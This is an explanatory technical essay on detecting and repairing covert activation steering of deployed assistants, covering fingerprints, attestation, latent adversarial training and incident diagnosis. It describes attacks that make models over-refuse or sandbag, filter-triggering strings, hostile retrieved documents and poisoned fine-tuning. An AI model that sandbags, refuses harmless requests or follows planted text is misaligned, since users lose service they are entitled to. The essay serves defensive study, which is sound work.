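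Without a seed, a customer can ask for answers at temperature zero, where the server should always choose the most likely token. This works today for open models, but a provider could serve the promised model only when the temperature is zero. Outsiders can't check closed models such as Claude and GPT this way because they need the weights. The developer of a closed model can still use the method to check a company that hosts it.

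### Fingerprints of the activations

If the provider cooperates, the server can send a small summary of its activations with each answer. *TOPLOC* keeps the 128 largest values from the last layer once every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes. The checker runs the same text through a trusted copy and counts how many of the 128 values have the wrong exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. The check fails if more than 38 exponents are wrong.

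On honest servers with different hardware and software, the count never exceeded 28. Swapping the model gave at least 125 and adding a hidden system prompt gave at least 67, so the method made no errors in these tests. One of the hidden prompts told the model to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty, which resembles an attack that makes an assistant refuse one topic. But a hidden prompt is present in every request and can alter the activations even when the user asks about something else. A conditional vector alters them only when its condition is met, so only fingerprints from affected answers would reveal it. *TOPLOC* also warns that slight changes to a prompt or the weights are much harder to detect.

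*DiFR* describes a shorter fingerprint. The server and the checker use the same random matrix to reduce each activation to a few numbers, then compare the results. This method detected 4-bit compression from two tokens and used 25 to 75% less data than earlier fingerprints.

Activation fingerprints show that the declared model would have the recorded activations when reading the answer, but not that it wrote the answer. A provider could therefore produce the text in some other way and take the fingerprint from an honest copy of the model. *DiFR* argues that this would save the provider no money, because it still has to run the declared model. That extra cost is a weak deterrent to someone who steers a model to harm its users, so the weakness matters more for steering than for compression. Using the fingerprint together with the seed-based token check closes most of this gap, since that check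 also covers how the server chose the words.

| Method | Changes in the published tests | Can customers check answers they have already received? |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | Compression, watermarks, fine-tuning, different models | No, it needs repeated answers to chosen prompts |
| Zhu and colleagues' test | Compression, hidden prompts, fine-tuning, different models | Yes, but only many answers together |
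| Token probabilities | Fine-tuning, LoRA, deleted weights, random noise | Not as designed |
| Token check in *DiFR* | Compression, wrong seed or temperature, sampling faults | Yes, with the weights, full prompt and seed |
| *TOPLOC* | Different models, precision and hidden prompts | Yes, if the server saved a genuine fingerprint |

### Proofs for models with secret weights

Developers of closed models could let outsiders check answers without publishing the weights. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a cryptographic hash of its model, which ties the provider to that model without revealing it. With each answer, the server returns a commitment to the token scores it used, so it can't change them afterwards. An auditor sends requests that look ordinary, waits for the answers, and only then reveals who they are and demands a proof.

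By then the provider can no longer choose to behave honestly for the auditor. It could still have steered the model for other customers, so customers must be able to demand proofs themselves. The server must keep about 1 KB of data per token until the deadline for requesting an audit passes.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* has the client recompute selected blocks of layers inside protected hardware, which hides the weights from the client. Purely mathematical proofs would remove the need to trust special hardware, but they are still far too slow. *TOPLOC* estimates that zkLLM, which uses such proofs, would need about 23 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, and 18 days to check it.

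### Attested hardware

The strongest evidence comes from servers that can prove what software they are running. They rely on the same kind of protected hardware, known as a trusted execution environment. At startup, the hardware computes a digest of what has been loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip, producing a signed statement called an attestation. A customer compares the digest with one that the developer or an independent auditor has published.

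NVIDIA supports this on its recent data-centre chips. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with Llama 3 8B on one H100. With 64 requests running at once, throughput fell by 2.9% and the wait for the first token rose by 16%. With a single request, throughput fell by 15%. These slowdowns seem small enough for a commercial service, although they might differ for a large model spread over many chips.

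Attestation has no statistical error rate, and its value depends on what the digest covers. A digest of the weights would look perfect on a steered server, because steering leaves the weights alone. Camargo therefore proposes signing several digests together:

attestation = Sign(weights, intervention policy, sampling settings, server code, time)

The intervention policy has to include every steering vector, its strength and the conditions for using it. If the approved code accepts vectors with individual requests, as vLLM-Lens does, someone could steer an answer without changing the digests. The policy also has to cover hidden instructions and proxies between the customer and the protected server. Camargo adds a signed log of policy changes, because a provider can run the same named model with different interventions on different days.

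With all of this in place, a server that steered one customer would have to attest to the rule that singled them out. An auditor would still have to read and judge the policy, since attestation shows only that the declared policy ran. Customers would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider would have to agree to the arrangement.

### What promises can add

Few providers offer these proofs, and a user of a closed model cannot reliably detect steering aimed only at them. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, which the research group Forethought wrote in response to the Fable 5 episode, proposes that AI companies make public commitments in the meantime.

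One proposal is for companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions. Forethought adds that companies should disclose permitted interventions prominently. If prominence weren't required, Anthropic could have argued that its original safeguard complied with the pledge, because the system card described it.

A pledge also gives employees a clear standard. Without one, an engineer who learns of a secret rule for degrading certain answers might be unsure whether it is wrong or merely confidential. Forethought argues that if the company had promised not to have such rules, reporting one would be as reasonable as reporting a breach of the company's published rules for its model. Employees can discover things that outside tests can't, including steering aimed at a single person. But this protection works only if someone outside the group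 responsible finds out and is willing to report it.

Forethought also suggests a "system spec". Companies such as Anthropic already publish a specification of how they train a model to behave, and a system spec would apply the same standards to everything that shapes an answer, including classifiers, hidden prompts and steering. Claude's constitution, for example, says that Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging". The hidden safeguard pushed the deployed system toward such sandbagging while that document stayed the same.

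Forethought admits such pledges are rather weak protection and expects third-party verification to replace them eventually. It also warns that once a company has built a way to steer selected users, governments could press the company to use it for other purposes. A public pledge would at least make it harder for the company to comply secretly.

Providers have good reason to keep parts of some safeguards secret. If a provider publishes exactly what its classifier looks for, it helps people who want to build weapons or break into computer systems word their requests to avoid detection. Attackers can learn even from a notice that a request was blocked, which was Anthropic's reason for hiding its safeguard. Banks similarly don't tell customers exactly which payments will trigger a fraud check, and few people object.

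That argument supports hiding how a detector works much more strongly than secretly giving people worse answers. A bank that suspects fraud stops the payment rather than secretly sending a smaller amount. A provider can tell everyone which subjects it restricts and what happens to flagged requests, while keeping the classifier and its thresholds confidential. Camargo's digests suit this arrangement because a provider can publish the digest of a secret policy and show the policy only to authorised auditors, who could then confirm that the safeguard running today is the one they reviewed.

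## Training models to resist steering

Besides restricting and detecting steering, a developer can train a model so that moderate steering affects its answers less. The main method is latent adversarial training, where "latent" means the model's internal activations. Researchers have used it against several kinds of failure, including backdoors, but most recent work targets jailbreaks, so it protects refusals of harmful requests. Much less is known about protecting answers to harmless requests.

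### Two steps that work against each other

Latent adversarial training puts one optimisation inside another:

min over θ of [ max over δ of L(θ, h + δ, y) ], where the length of δ is at most ε

Here θ stands for the model's weights, h for the activation that a request produces, and y for the response the developer wants. The loss L is high when the model is unlikely to give that response. The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches for the disturbance δ, of length at most ε, that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that disturbance. Training alternates between the two steps because each change to the weights may create a new weakness.

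In the earlier two-dimensional example, the soup request lies at (1.2, 0.9) and the model refuses when the first coordinate is 2 or more. If ε is 1, the inner step finds the disturbance (1, 0), which raises the first coordinate to 2.2 and causes a refusal. The outer step might change the weights so that the request's first coordinate is 0.9 instead. The worst permitted disturbance then raises it only to 1.9, and the model answers. Steering of strength 1.2 would still make the model refuse.

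Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the inner step a specific target. Earlier versions had looked for any disturbance that moved the model away from the wanted response. Theirs looked for one that made a particular harmful response more likely, and the outer step trained the model to refuse anyway. They disturbed four layers at once, each with its own limit, and only at the tokens of the prompt. For Llama 3 8B they combined this with a similar method that disturbs the input embeddings:

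| Measure | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of attacks that write the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Success of attacks that search for a disruptive string of text | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The adversarial training needed about nine times as many passes through the model as ordinary refusal training. R2D2, an older method that searches for hostile prompts during training, needed more than 6,500 times as many. Each adversarial training run took less than 12 hours on one data-centre GPU.

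These tests used hostile prompts, so they do not show how the trained model behaves when someone adds a steering vector. However, the training is more like steering than like a jailbreak.

### Simulating many kinds of jailbreak

Training against one harmful target exposes the model to a narrow range of disturbances. *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen et al., May 2026) uses an inner step with no target, which searches for vectors that cause large, consistent changes at a later layer when added at an early one. On average, 148 of 512 such vectors made Llama 3 8B comply with a given harmful request, and 267 made Mistral 7B comply.

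The outer step in that paper trains a small separate network to steer jailbreaks towards refusal, without changing the model's weights. On Mistral 7B, this cut the average harmfulness score under one attack from 63.3% to 7.1%, or to 15.5% when the attacker knew about the network and optimised prompts against it. This is useful against hostile users, but anyone who controls the server can switch the network off.

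Five months later, the same research group built the defence into the model's weights in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their method has an inner step that optimises 64 vectors together. It adds each vector at layer 10, records the average change at layer 20, and makes these changes the columns of a matrix C. It then maximises the nuclear norm of C, the sum of its singular values. Two changes of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 2 if they are at right angles, but only √2 (about 1.41) if they are identical. Maximising the norm therefore favours vectors whose effects are strong and different.

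The outer step trains LoRA adapters to refuse harmful requests under these vectors. One experiment on Qwen2.5 7B comes close to directly testing resistance to steering, because it measured how likely refusals remained under a set of 512 vectors. A model trained to refuse without any vectors applied learned its training data fastest but was the most vulnerable. Training on the 64 most dissimilar vectors worked as well as training on all 512, so the variety of the vectors seems to matter more than their number.

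Optimising the vectors together also took less time, at 0.012 seconds per disturbance compared with 0.85 seconds for Sheshadri and colleagues' method, but it required roughly 64 times as much memory for activations.

### More false refusals

Both of these papers measured false refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, all five training methods raised the rate on all three models. Three of them are shown here:

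| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues' method | 21.5% | 38.4% | 4.7% |
| ReFAT, which removes the refusal direction during training | 16.7% | 29.9% | 3.6% |
| The method with 64 vectors | 12.5% | 19.5% | 4.2% |

Sheshadri and colleagues had found almost no drop in Llama 3 8B's compliance with harmless requests, but they used a different set of requests and counted refusals by matching phrases. Results also vary between papers from the same group. For Mistral 7B trained with Sheshadri and colleagues' method, *Steering Beyond the Support* reports a false refusal rate of 32.3%, seven times the figure in the table. Differences in training data or settings could explain the gap, so a developer would need to measure the false refusal rate on its own model.

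The two-dimensional example suggests why this training causes false refusals. Harmful requests average 3 on the first coordinate. To keep refusing them after steering lowers that average by 1.4, to 1.6, the model could lower its threshold from 2 to 1.5. The model would then refuse a harmless request at 1.6 even without steering. A push of 0.3, instead of 0.8, would be enough to make it refuse the soup request, which is at 1.2. Training against jailbreaks could therefore make a model easier to steer into false refusals, though nobody appears to have tested this on a real model.

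*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to keep refusing after its known refusal directions are removed. It warns that repeatedly removing directions can lead a model to refuse everything, and adds a term to the training objective to preserve ordinary behaviour. In engineering, a system that fails closed locks when something breaks. This is sensible protection against misuse, but an attacker trying to disable an assistant wants it to refuse.

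### Adversarial training in embedding space

The same two-step method can disturb the input embeddings instead of the activations at later layers. Researchers had used versions of it on older language models such as BERT, and *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) applied it to large language models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that searching for hostile prompts takes a lot of computation, while gradient descent can quickly find a harmful change to the embeddings. The training objective is the sum of a loss for unsafe responses under attack and a loss that preserves the model's usefulness.

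*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) lists training times of 5 to 11 hours for embedding-space adversarial training and 45 to 90 minutes for latent adversarial training. Both methods used at least 150,000 harmless examples and made the models less useful. Latent training left Llama 2 with a utility score of only 0.13. The paper's method trains on 66 statements about personality traits and is meant to balance safety and usefulness better.

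*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation needed for adversarial training by training small interventions instead of all the model's weights, and by running the inner step on a cut-down copy of the model. The evidence so far covers only language models used as classifiers, which output a label instead of a written answer.

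Embedding-space training prepares a model for limited changes to the embeddings of real text, but a malicious soft prompt adds new vectors that may lie far from every token's embedding. A server that accepts prompt embeddings would still need to check them.

### An objective that would protect useful answers

To protect usefulness, the inner step would have to attack harmless requests. A suitable objective is

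min over θ of [ max over δ of D(original answer, answer under δ) ], where the length of δ is at most ε

The requests are harmless, and D measures how much the model's token probabilities differ from those of the original, undisturbed model. The inner step would search for the disturbance that changes the answer most, and the outer step would train the model to answer as the original model does despite that disturbance.

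The outer training objective in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* includes a term that penalises the model for departing from the original answers to harmless requests while a steering vector is active. However, the inner step chooses those vectors using only harmful requests, so training never includes vectors designed to make the model refuse harmless requests or write careless code.

A general measure of change may not be enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the untargeted method did about as well as their targeted one against some attacks but much worse against others. The inner step should therefore also aim at particular failures, such as a refusal, an output that ends the conversation, or a plausible wrong answer. For silent degradation, the developer could use pairs of programs, one that passes every test and one that misses an unusual case. The disturbances should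 also cover the tokens of the reply, because real steering often affects them too.

The developer would have to keep the training term for refusing harmful requests, or the model could avoid false refusals by refusing less. In the example, harmless and harmful requests average 1 and 3, so a threshold at 2 protects both averages only against pushes shorter than 1. Moving the threshold would protect one group more and the other less, so resisting larger pushes in both directions requires moving the groups further apart. Nobody appears to have trained a model this way and then counted its false refusals under steering.

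### Models that correct themselves in mid-answer

Some resistance to steering appears without special training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, while steering them towards unrelated subjects. Sometimes a model went off topic, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the question while the steering continued. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then restarted with a mostly correct explanation.

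Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of about 4,900 steered responses. The four smaller models, from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, did so in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. The experiment included only one large model, so its higher rate might come from its training or design rather than its size.

To look for a mechanism, McKenzie and colleagues compared the features active when an answer matched its question with those active when it didn't. They identified 26 candidate features and switched them off during steering. They also tried prompting the model to return to the question whenever it noticed itself drifting.

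| Llama 3.3 70B under steering | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 candidate features switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features switched off | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Instruction added | 31.7% | 14.8% |

The drop to 2.8% is good evidence that the candidate features contribute to self-correction, since random features had no such effect. A check on 20 new questions adds little evidence. McKenzie and colleagues describe reductions of 30 to 45%, but switching off all 26 features lowered the rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of about three answers. About half of the features were no more active in mismatched answers than in matching ones, so the set is not a simple detector of off-topic text.

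Reading its own off-topic text may be enough to make the model restart, without any internal sign of steering. When given the opening of an off-topic answer, an unsteered copy of the model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases and nearly always succeeded. In a matched comparison, the steered model restarted in only 2 to 3% of cases and succeeded about half the time. Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain, because the model's own corrections kept it there better than an equally long on-topic passage did.

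This makes self-correction a poor defence against subtle attacks. Code with a missing check, for example, does not look off-topic. The study also left out features with abstract labels, such as "The assistant should reject the user's request diplomatically", because models struggle to recognise such steering as abnormal. It therefore tested little of the steering that causes false refusals.

McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on written examples of self-correction, which made up 10 to 90% of the training data. Restarts rose steadily with that share, but the proportion of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. They did not steer the model during training, but they suggest doing so as a next step, which would combine their examples with latent adversarial training.

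### What training cannot withstand

Adversarial training prepares a model for disturbances up to a chosen size ε, but an attacker who sets the steering strength λ can exceed it. Raising ε can make the model worse. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, a strength of 15 worked best for Qwen2.5 7B, and stronger disturbances led to more false refusals, less helpful answers and slightly weaker protection against jailbreaks.

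Training cannot protect a model from an attacker with full write access to its activations. The attacker could replace every activation at one layer with the same fixed vector. The later layers would then receive no information about the user's request, so no set of weights could produce a relevant answer.

Less drastic attacks can also get around the training, such as steering a layer it did not cover or making a new vector from the trained model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas and Petrova, 2025) found that latent adversarial training made Llama 2 7B more robust to vectors taken from other versions of the model, but more vulnerable to vectors made from its own activations. The training had concentrated refusal into a cleaner direction. The attacks in the study removed refusal, but a cleaner direction might also make refusal easier to cause.

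These limits matter less if the server restricts steering strength. An operator who must load outside vectors could cap each one at

λ ≤ ε / length of v

so that the disturbance stays within the range used in training. With ε = 5 and a vector of length 2.5, the cap would be 2. If several vectors act at the same layer, the cap has to apply to their sum. The operator would still have to test the model under those vectors, since training may not have covered their directions, and restrict write access so that nobody can bypass the cap.

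### When resistance gets in the way

A model trained to resist an attacker's steering vector may also resist its developer's. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish harmful steering from beneficial steering. This conflict is greatest for refusal, because a vector that steers a model towards refusal may be a safety measure against jailbreaks or an attack that disables the assistant. The steering network in *Steering Beyond the Support* would work less well on a model trained to resist steering towards refusal.

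Training models to resist steering would also hinder researchers and evaluators, who steer models to learn how they work and to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. If a resistant model shows no dangerous ability under steering, the evaluator may not know whether the ability is absent or the steering failed. Developers would also find it harder to correct a fault quickly in a live model.

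Resistance to steering could help people who depend on models whose activations they don't control. A developer may release weights that strangers will host, and an operator may need vectors from an outside supplier. Resistance could limit the damage from a careless host or a poisoned vector file. It would offer users little protection from the developer, who can retrain the model or use hidden instructions. Anthropic's list of methods for Fable 5 included two alternatives to steering vectors.

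One compromise is to put the resistance in a LoRA adapter that researchers can remove, but an attacker with server access could remove it too. Another is to train the model to follow approved vectors and resist all others, though an attacker could copy or counteract an approved vector. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes models trained from the start to follow steering, but someone who can subtract a concept's direction from the models' activations can weaken that control about as much as they can weaken ordinary steering.

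For an operator that runs its own servers and uses steering for safety, I think restricting write access is better than resistance training, because it stops unauthorised vectors without weakening authorised ones. Resistance training is easier to justify when the developer can't control the server, provided it also protects answers to harmless requests.

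## Finding the cause of a degraded assistant and restoring service

When an assistant starts refusing harmless requests, stopping early or answering badly, its operator has to find the cause before choosing a repair. Steering can cause these problems, but so can software faults, over-broad filters, hostile documents and poisoned training data.

### Ordinary faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread requests across servers raised that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August.

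On 25 August, a bad setting on one type of chip began to make unlikely tokens probable. Some people who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply. At about the same time, new code for picking tokens exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token.

Some of these symptoms could have been mistaken for steering aimed at particular people, because once a request had reached the wrong server, that person's follow-up messages tended to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted, while others noticed nothing. An operator should check which servers handled users' requests before treating a difference between those users as a sign of an attack.

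Anthropic gives several reasons why the bugs were hard to notice. Its evaluations missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The symptoms and their frequency differed between platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. With the compiler bug, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

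Ordinary faults tend to follow particular machines or software versions, regardless of the subject of the request, so comparing hosts can help. On Amazon's service, misrouting never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the stray characters did not appear on other companies' platforms.

### Filters that block harmless requests

Many services run a safety filter beside the model, and the filter can fail while the model works normally. The day after Fable 5's launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the system switched him to a less capable model. The same question got a normal answer soon afterwards, and Anthropic said it was working to reduce such false alarms.

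The format of a refusal can show whether it came from a filter. According to Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals*, a filter refusal carries the stop reason "refusal" and usually a policy category, while a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. An operator who counts only failed requests will miss both, because the server reports them as successes. In Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn leaves the session idle and can carry the same stop reason as a normal finish, so when an agent seems to have stopped early, a filter may be the cause.

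Attackers can also trigger filters on purpose. Anthropic had published a test string that made Claude refuse, so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that anyone who could get this string into a document or shared chat could stop Claude from responding. The refusals continued as long as the string stayed in the conversation history. Anthropic had patched this by May 2026, but other text that triggers a filter can still make one conversation fail repeatedly while a new one works.

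Text that causes requests to be blocked need not look harmful. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) added strings of about 30 characters to harmless requests. Llama Guard 3, an open filter from Meta, then blocked more than 97% of those requests. The attack made GPT-4o, tested without a separate filter, refuse fewer than 16%. In their scenario, the attacker hides the string in a prompt template on the user's computer, so that person's requests fail whenever the template is used. Two existing defences weakened the attack, but they left the filter catching less than 30% of harmful requests and blocking more than 10% of harmless ones. The researchers recommend checking the whole path of a request by hand when many requests fail.

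A filter that reasons at length before deciding can also stall. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that hostile text could slow agents by a factor of up to 148, so an agent that hangs may be waiting for its filter.

### Documents that make answers evasive

Many assistants search a collection of documents and add the most relevant passages to the prompt. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) showed that one hostile document in the collection can cause a "soft failure", a fluent answer that discusses the question without settling it. For example, a model asked where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place normally answered Bass Lake, California. With the hostile document present, it also listed two other lakes, cited conflicting records and advised consulting several sources.

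The tests used up to 100 questions from each of three datasets, keeping only those that the system answered well without the attack. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for usefulness, and a score between 2 and 3.5 counted as a soft failure. On three older open models, the attack caused soft failures in 80 to 98% of cases and outright refusals in less than 15%. The hostile document had this effect even though the genuine passages were still in the prompt.

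Newer models resisted better, though none was immune. On general factual questions, the soft-failure rate was 54% for Qwen2.5 7B and 84% for Llama 3 8B. Documents written to attack Llama 2 7B also caused soft failures in commercial models, in 67% of cases on GPT-4.1 mini, 71% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Ordinary checks did little to stop the attack. On the factual questions, rewording the question lowered the rate of evasive answers only from 97% to 91%, and a filter for unnatural text performed close to chance. Having the model verify its own answer worked best on these questions, but 62% of answers were still evasive. On financial questions, the hostile documents read more smoothly than the genuine ones. Standard tests for refusals found almost nothing.

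A soft failure, in which a planted document makes the assistant's answers vague, looks very much like silent degradation by steering. The attacker only needs a way to add a document to the collection the assistant searches, not access to the server. Adding one is easiest when the collection includes web pages or user contributions. Reading the passages retrieved for a vague answer may reveal the cause, especially if they stress disagreement between sources on a question with a well-known answer.

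### Changes made in training

Poisoned fine-tuning data can change a model's weights. In a 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 10 examples in which the assistant refused a harmless request. The model then refused 57.4% of harmless test requests. With 20 examples that taught it to refuse only when an innocent-looking sentence was present, it refused 77.8% of requests containing that sentence. GPT-4o was much more resistant, refusing 2.3% and 12.5% of requests in the same two tests.

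In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4o on nine normal examples and one poisoned one, for less than $1. When asked to repeat something, the model then kept writing until it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens, compared with an average of 489 after clean fine-tuning. Its quality score on ordinary instructions stayed at 9.4 out of 10, so a routine test would have found nothing wrong. A user would see a reply that never finishes, and the operator would see a sudden rise in costs.

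Safety updates can also cause false refusals, as latent adversarial training did. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the defence cut the success rate of jailbreaks on Llama 3 8B to 5.46%, but the model then refused 75.96% of harmless requests that sounded risky. Probes trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones tended to classify these requests as harmful. Overcaution may therefore explain why a model refuses questions about poisons, but it is unlikely to explain refusals of requests that don't sound risky, such as a request for a soup recipe.

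| Cause | Typical symptoms | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault | Stray characters, broken code, erratic failures | Failures follow certain machines or software versions. |
| Over-broad filter | Refusals, or a switch to another model, on particular subjects | The response carries the filter's label. |
| Text that triggers a filter | Every request fails in one conversation or through one template | The label is present, and failures stop when the text is gone. |
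| Hostile document | Fluent answers that stress conflicting sources and settle nothing | Failures stop without that document. |
| Poisoned or overcautious training | Refusals, or output that never ends | A clean server with the same weights fails too, but earlier weights work. |
| Steering | Refusals or worse answers, perhaps for one topic or user | Failures stop without the vector and return with it. |

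### The tests in order

Before testing anything, the operator should copy the live settings, the loaded files and the logs, because an attacker can remove a vector in seconds. The operator should also check whether the refusals carry a filter's label. If they do, the investigation starts with the filter and the text it received. Otherwise, these tests narrow down the cause:

1. Replay the failed requests on a clean copy of the model. This copy runs the approved weights on a separate machine, without vectors, adapters or plugins, and receives exactly the same text, including hidden instructions and retrieved passages. If it fails too, the cause is in the text or the weights. If it works, the cause is somewhere in the live service.
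2. Remove the retrieved text. For evasive answers, it is better to remove one passage at a time, because a model with no documents may be vague simply for lack of facts. If several passages might be hostile, try each one alone as well. The same test works for prompt templates and earlier turns of the conversation.
3. Remove the loaded vectors and adapters, one at a time, on a live server that has stopped taking customers' requests. Put each one back and check whether the failures return.
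4. Compare users and topics. This shows how far the problem extends and whether steering depends on a condition, but the comparison also has to account for which machine served each user.
5. Inspect the change log for whatever changed just before the failures began.

The operator checks the log last because a busy service changes constantly, and a change made just before the trouble began may be unrelated to it. Once the earlier tests have pointed to one component, the operator has far fewer entries to read.

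If the clean copy works but removing the listed files does not help, the operator should suspect an unlisted hook or a fault in the server software or hardware. Recomputing a layer, as described under detection on the server, can find steering that isn't listed.

A customer of a closed model can't run the first or third test. They can still start a new conversation, remove their own documents, and send the same requests from another account or through another host.

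### An invented incident

Suppose an online pharmacy's assistant normally refuses 4% of harmless questions about medicines. It uses retrieved leaflets, an adapter that sets its tone, and a steering vector that shortens its replies. One Monday, customers complain that it won't answer. The refusals are ordinary text with no filter label. Engineers copy the server's state, take 200 harmless medicine questions from the logs, and run them under each condition.

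| Condition | Refused, out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Live server, nothing changed | 62 | 31% |
| Clean copy, same text | 9 | 4.5% |
| Live server, leaflets removed | 60 | 30% |
| Live server, adapter removed | 61 | 30.5% |
| Live server, vector removed | 8 | 4% |
| Live server, vector put back | 63 | 31.5% |
| Clean copy with only the vector and its settings added | 61 | 30.5% |

With 200 questions, two rates near 30% can differ by about nine percentage points by chance, so the small changes in the third and fourth rows are within the range of chance. The clean copy's result rules out the weights and the text as causes. The result without leaflets is consistent with this, and the next row rules out the adapter.

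Removing the vector brings the rate back to normal, but this alone doesn't prove the vector was responsible. Reloading the server might have cleared some other fault, and Anthropic's compiler bug appeared and disappeared with unrelated changes. The last row isolates the effect of steering, because adding the vector to a working machine reproduces the whole problem.

The engineers then compare refusal rates across users and topics. New and old accounts have nearly the same rate, so the vector does not seem to target particular customers. The assistant still refuses 4% of questions about cleaning products, the same as before. An always-on push towards refusal would probably have raised that rate too, which suggests that the vector acts only on questions about medicines.

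Finally, the change log shows that someone replaced the vector file at 02:10 on Sunday through a maintenance account, and the new file's digest does not match the approved one. The log entry doesn't establish a motive, since an engineer who installed an experimental file by mistake would leave the same one.

### Restoring service

The quickest repair is usually to restore the last signed set of files, including the vectors and their settings. The operator can do this before fully understanding the cause. Anthropic never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. If the suspect vector is a safeguard, the operator should replace it with the approved version instead of running without one.

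The operator should also clear any results the server cached while steering was on, and restart affected conversations, because a repaired model may keep refusing if the history contains several of its own refusals. Anthropic tells developers to remove or reword the turn that caused a filter refusal, or to clear the history. If a hostile document caused the problem, the operator has to remove it from the collection, or the next search will retrieve it again.

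A repair can cause new problems. In August 2025, Anthropic removed a workaround it had used since December 2024 for a related token-picking bug. It believed it had fixed the underlying cause, but removing the workaround exposed the deeper compiler bug. The pharmacy should therefore rerun its 200 questions after the rollback, before sending customers back to the server.

Next, the operator should revoke the access that made the change possible. In the invented incident, that means closing the maintenance account's sessions, replacing its passwords and keys, and checking every other file it touched. If the attacker may have reached the signing keys, the operator must also replace those and can't rely on recent signatures. After a document attack, the operator should revoke the permission that let the attacker add documents to the collection.

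The pharmacy should keep the logs, the test results, and the unapproved vector with its settings in the same protected storage as its intervention records. Any copied conversations may contain medical details, so the pharmacy should delete them when it no longer needs them for the investigation.

Affected users need to know what happened, especially if they received worse answers instead of refusals. Suppose the pharmacy handled 12,000 medicine questions while the vector was active. The number of extra refusals is about

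12,000 × (0.31 − 0.04) = 3,240

The pharmacy should also write to people who received answers during those hours, because the vector may have made those answers worse. The notice should list the times, the subjects affected and any advice they should recheck.

Anthropic's public notices are an example of how to inform users in stages. *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on Anthropic's status page, announced on 12 September 2025 that the company had found the causes, deployed fixes and would publish a technical account. Anthropic published that account, with dates and the models affected, on 17 September, but this was six weeks after the first bug began.

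The last step is to add the case to the regression tests, which check after every change that old problems have not returned. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, because its pre-release tests had missed the routing error. The pharmacy could run its 200 questions on the live service every day and investigate if the assistant refuses 17 or more. At the normal refusal rate of 4%, this threshold would cause roughly one false alarm a year, and it would catch a rise to 12% about 95% of the time. The questions cover only medicines, so the pharmacy needs similar sets for its other important subjects. It also needs some written answers that a person or another model grades for quality.
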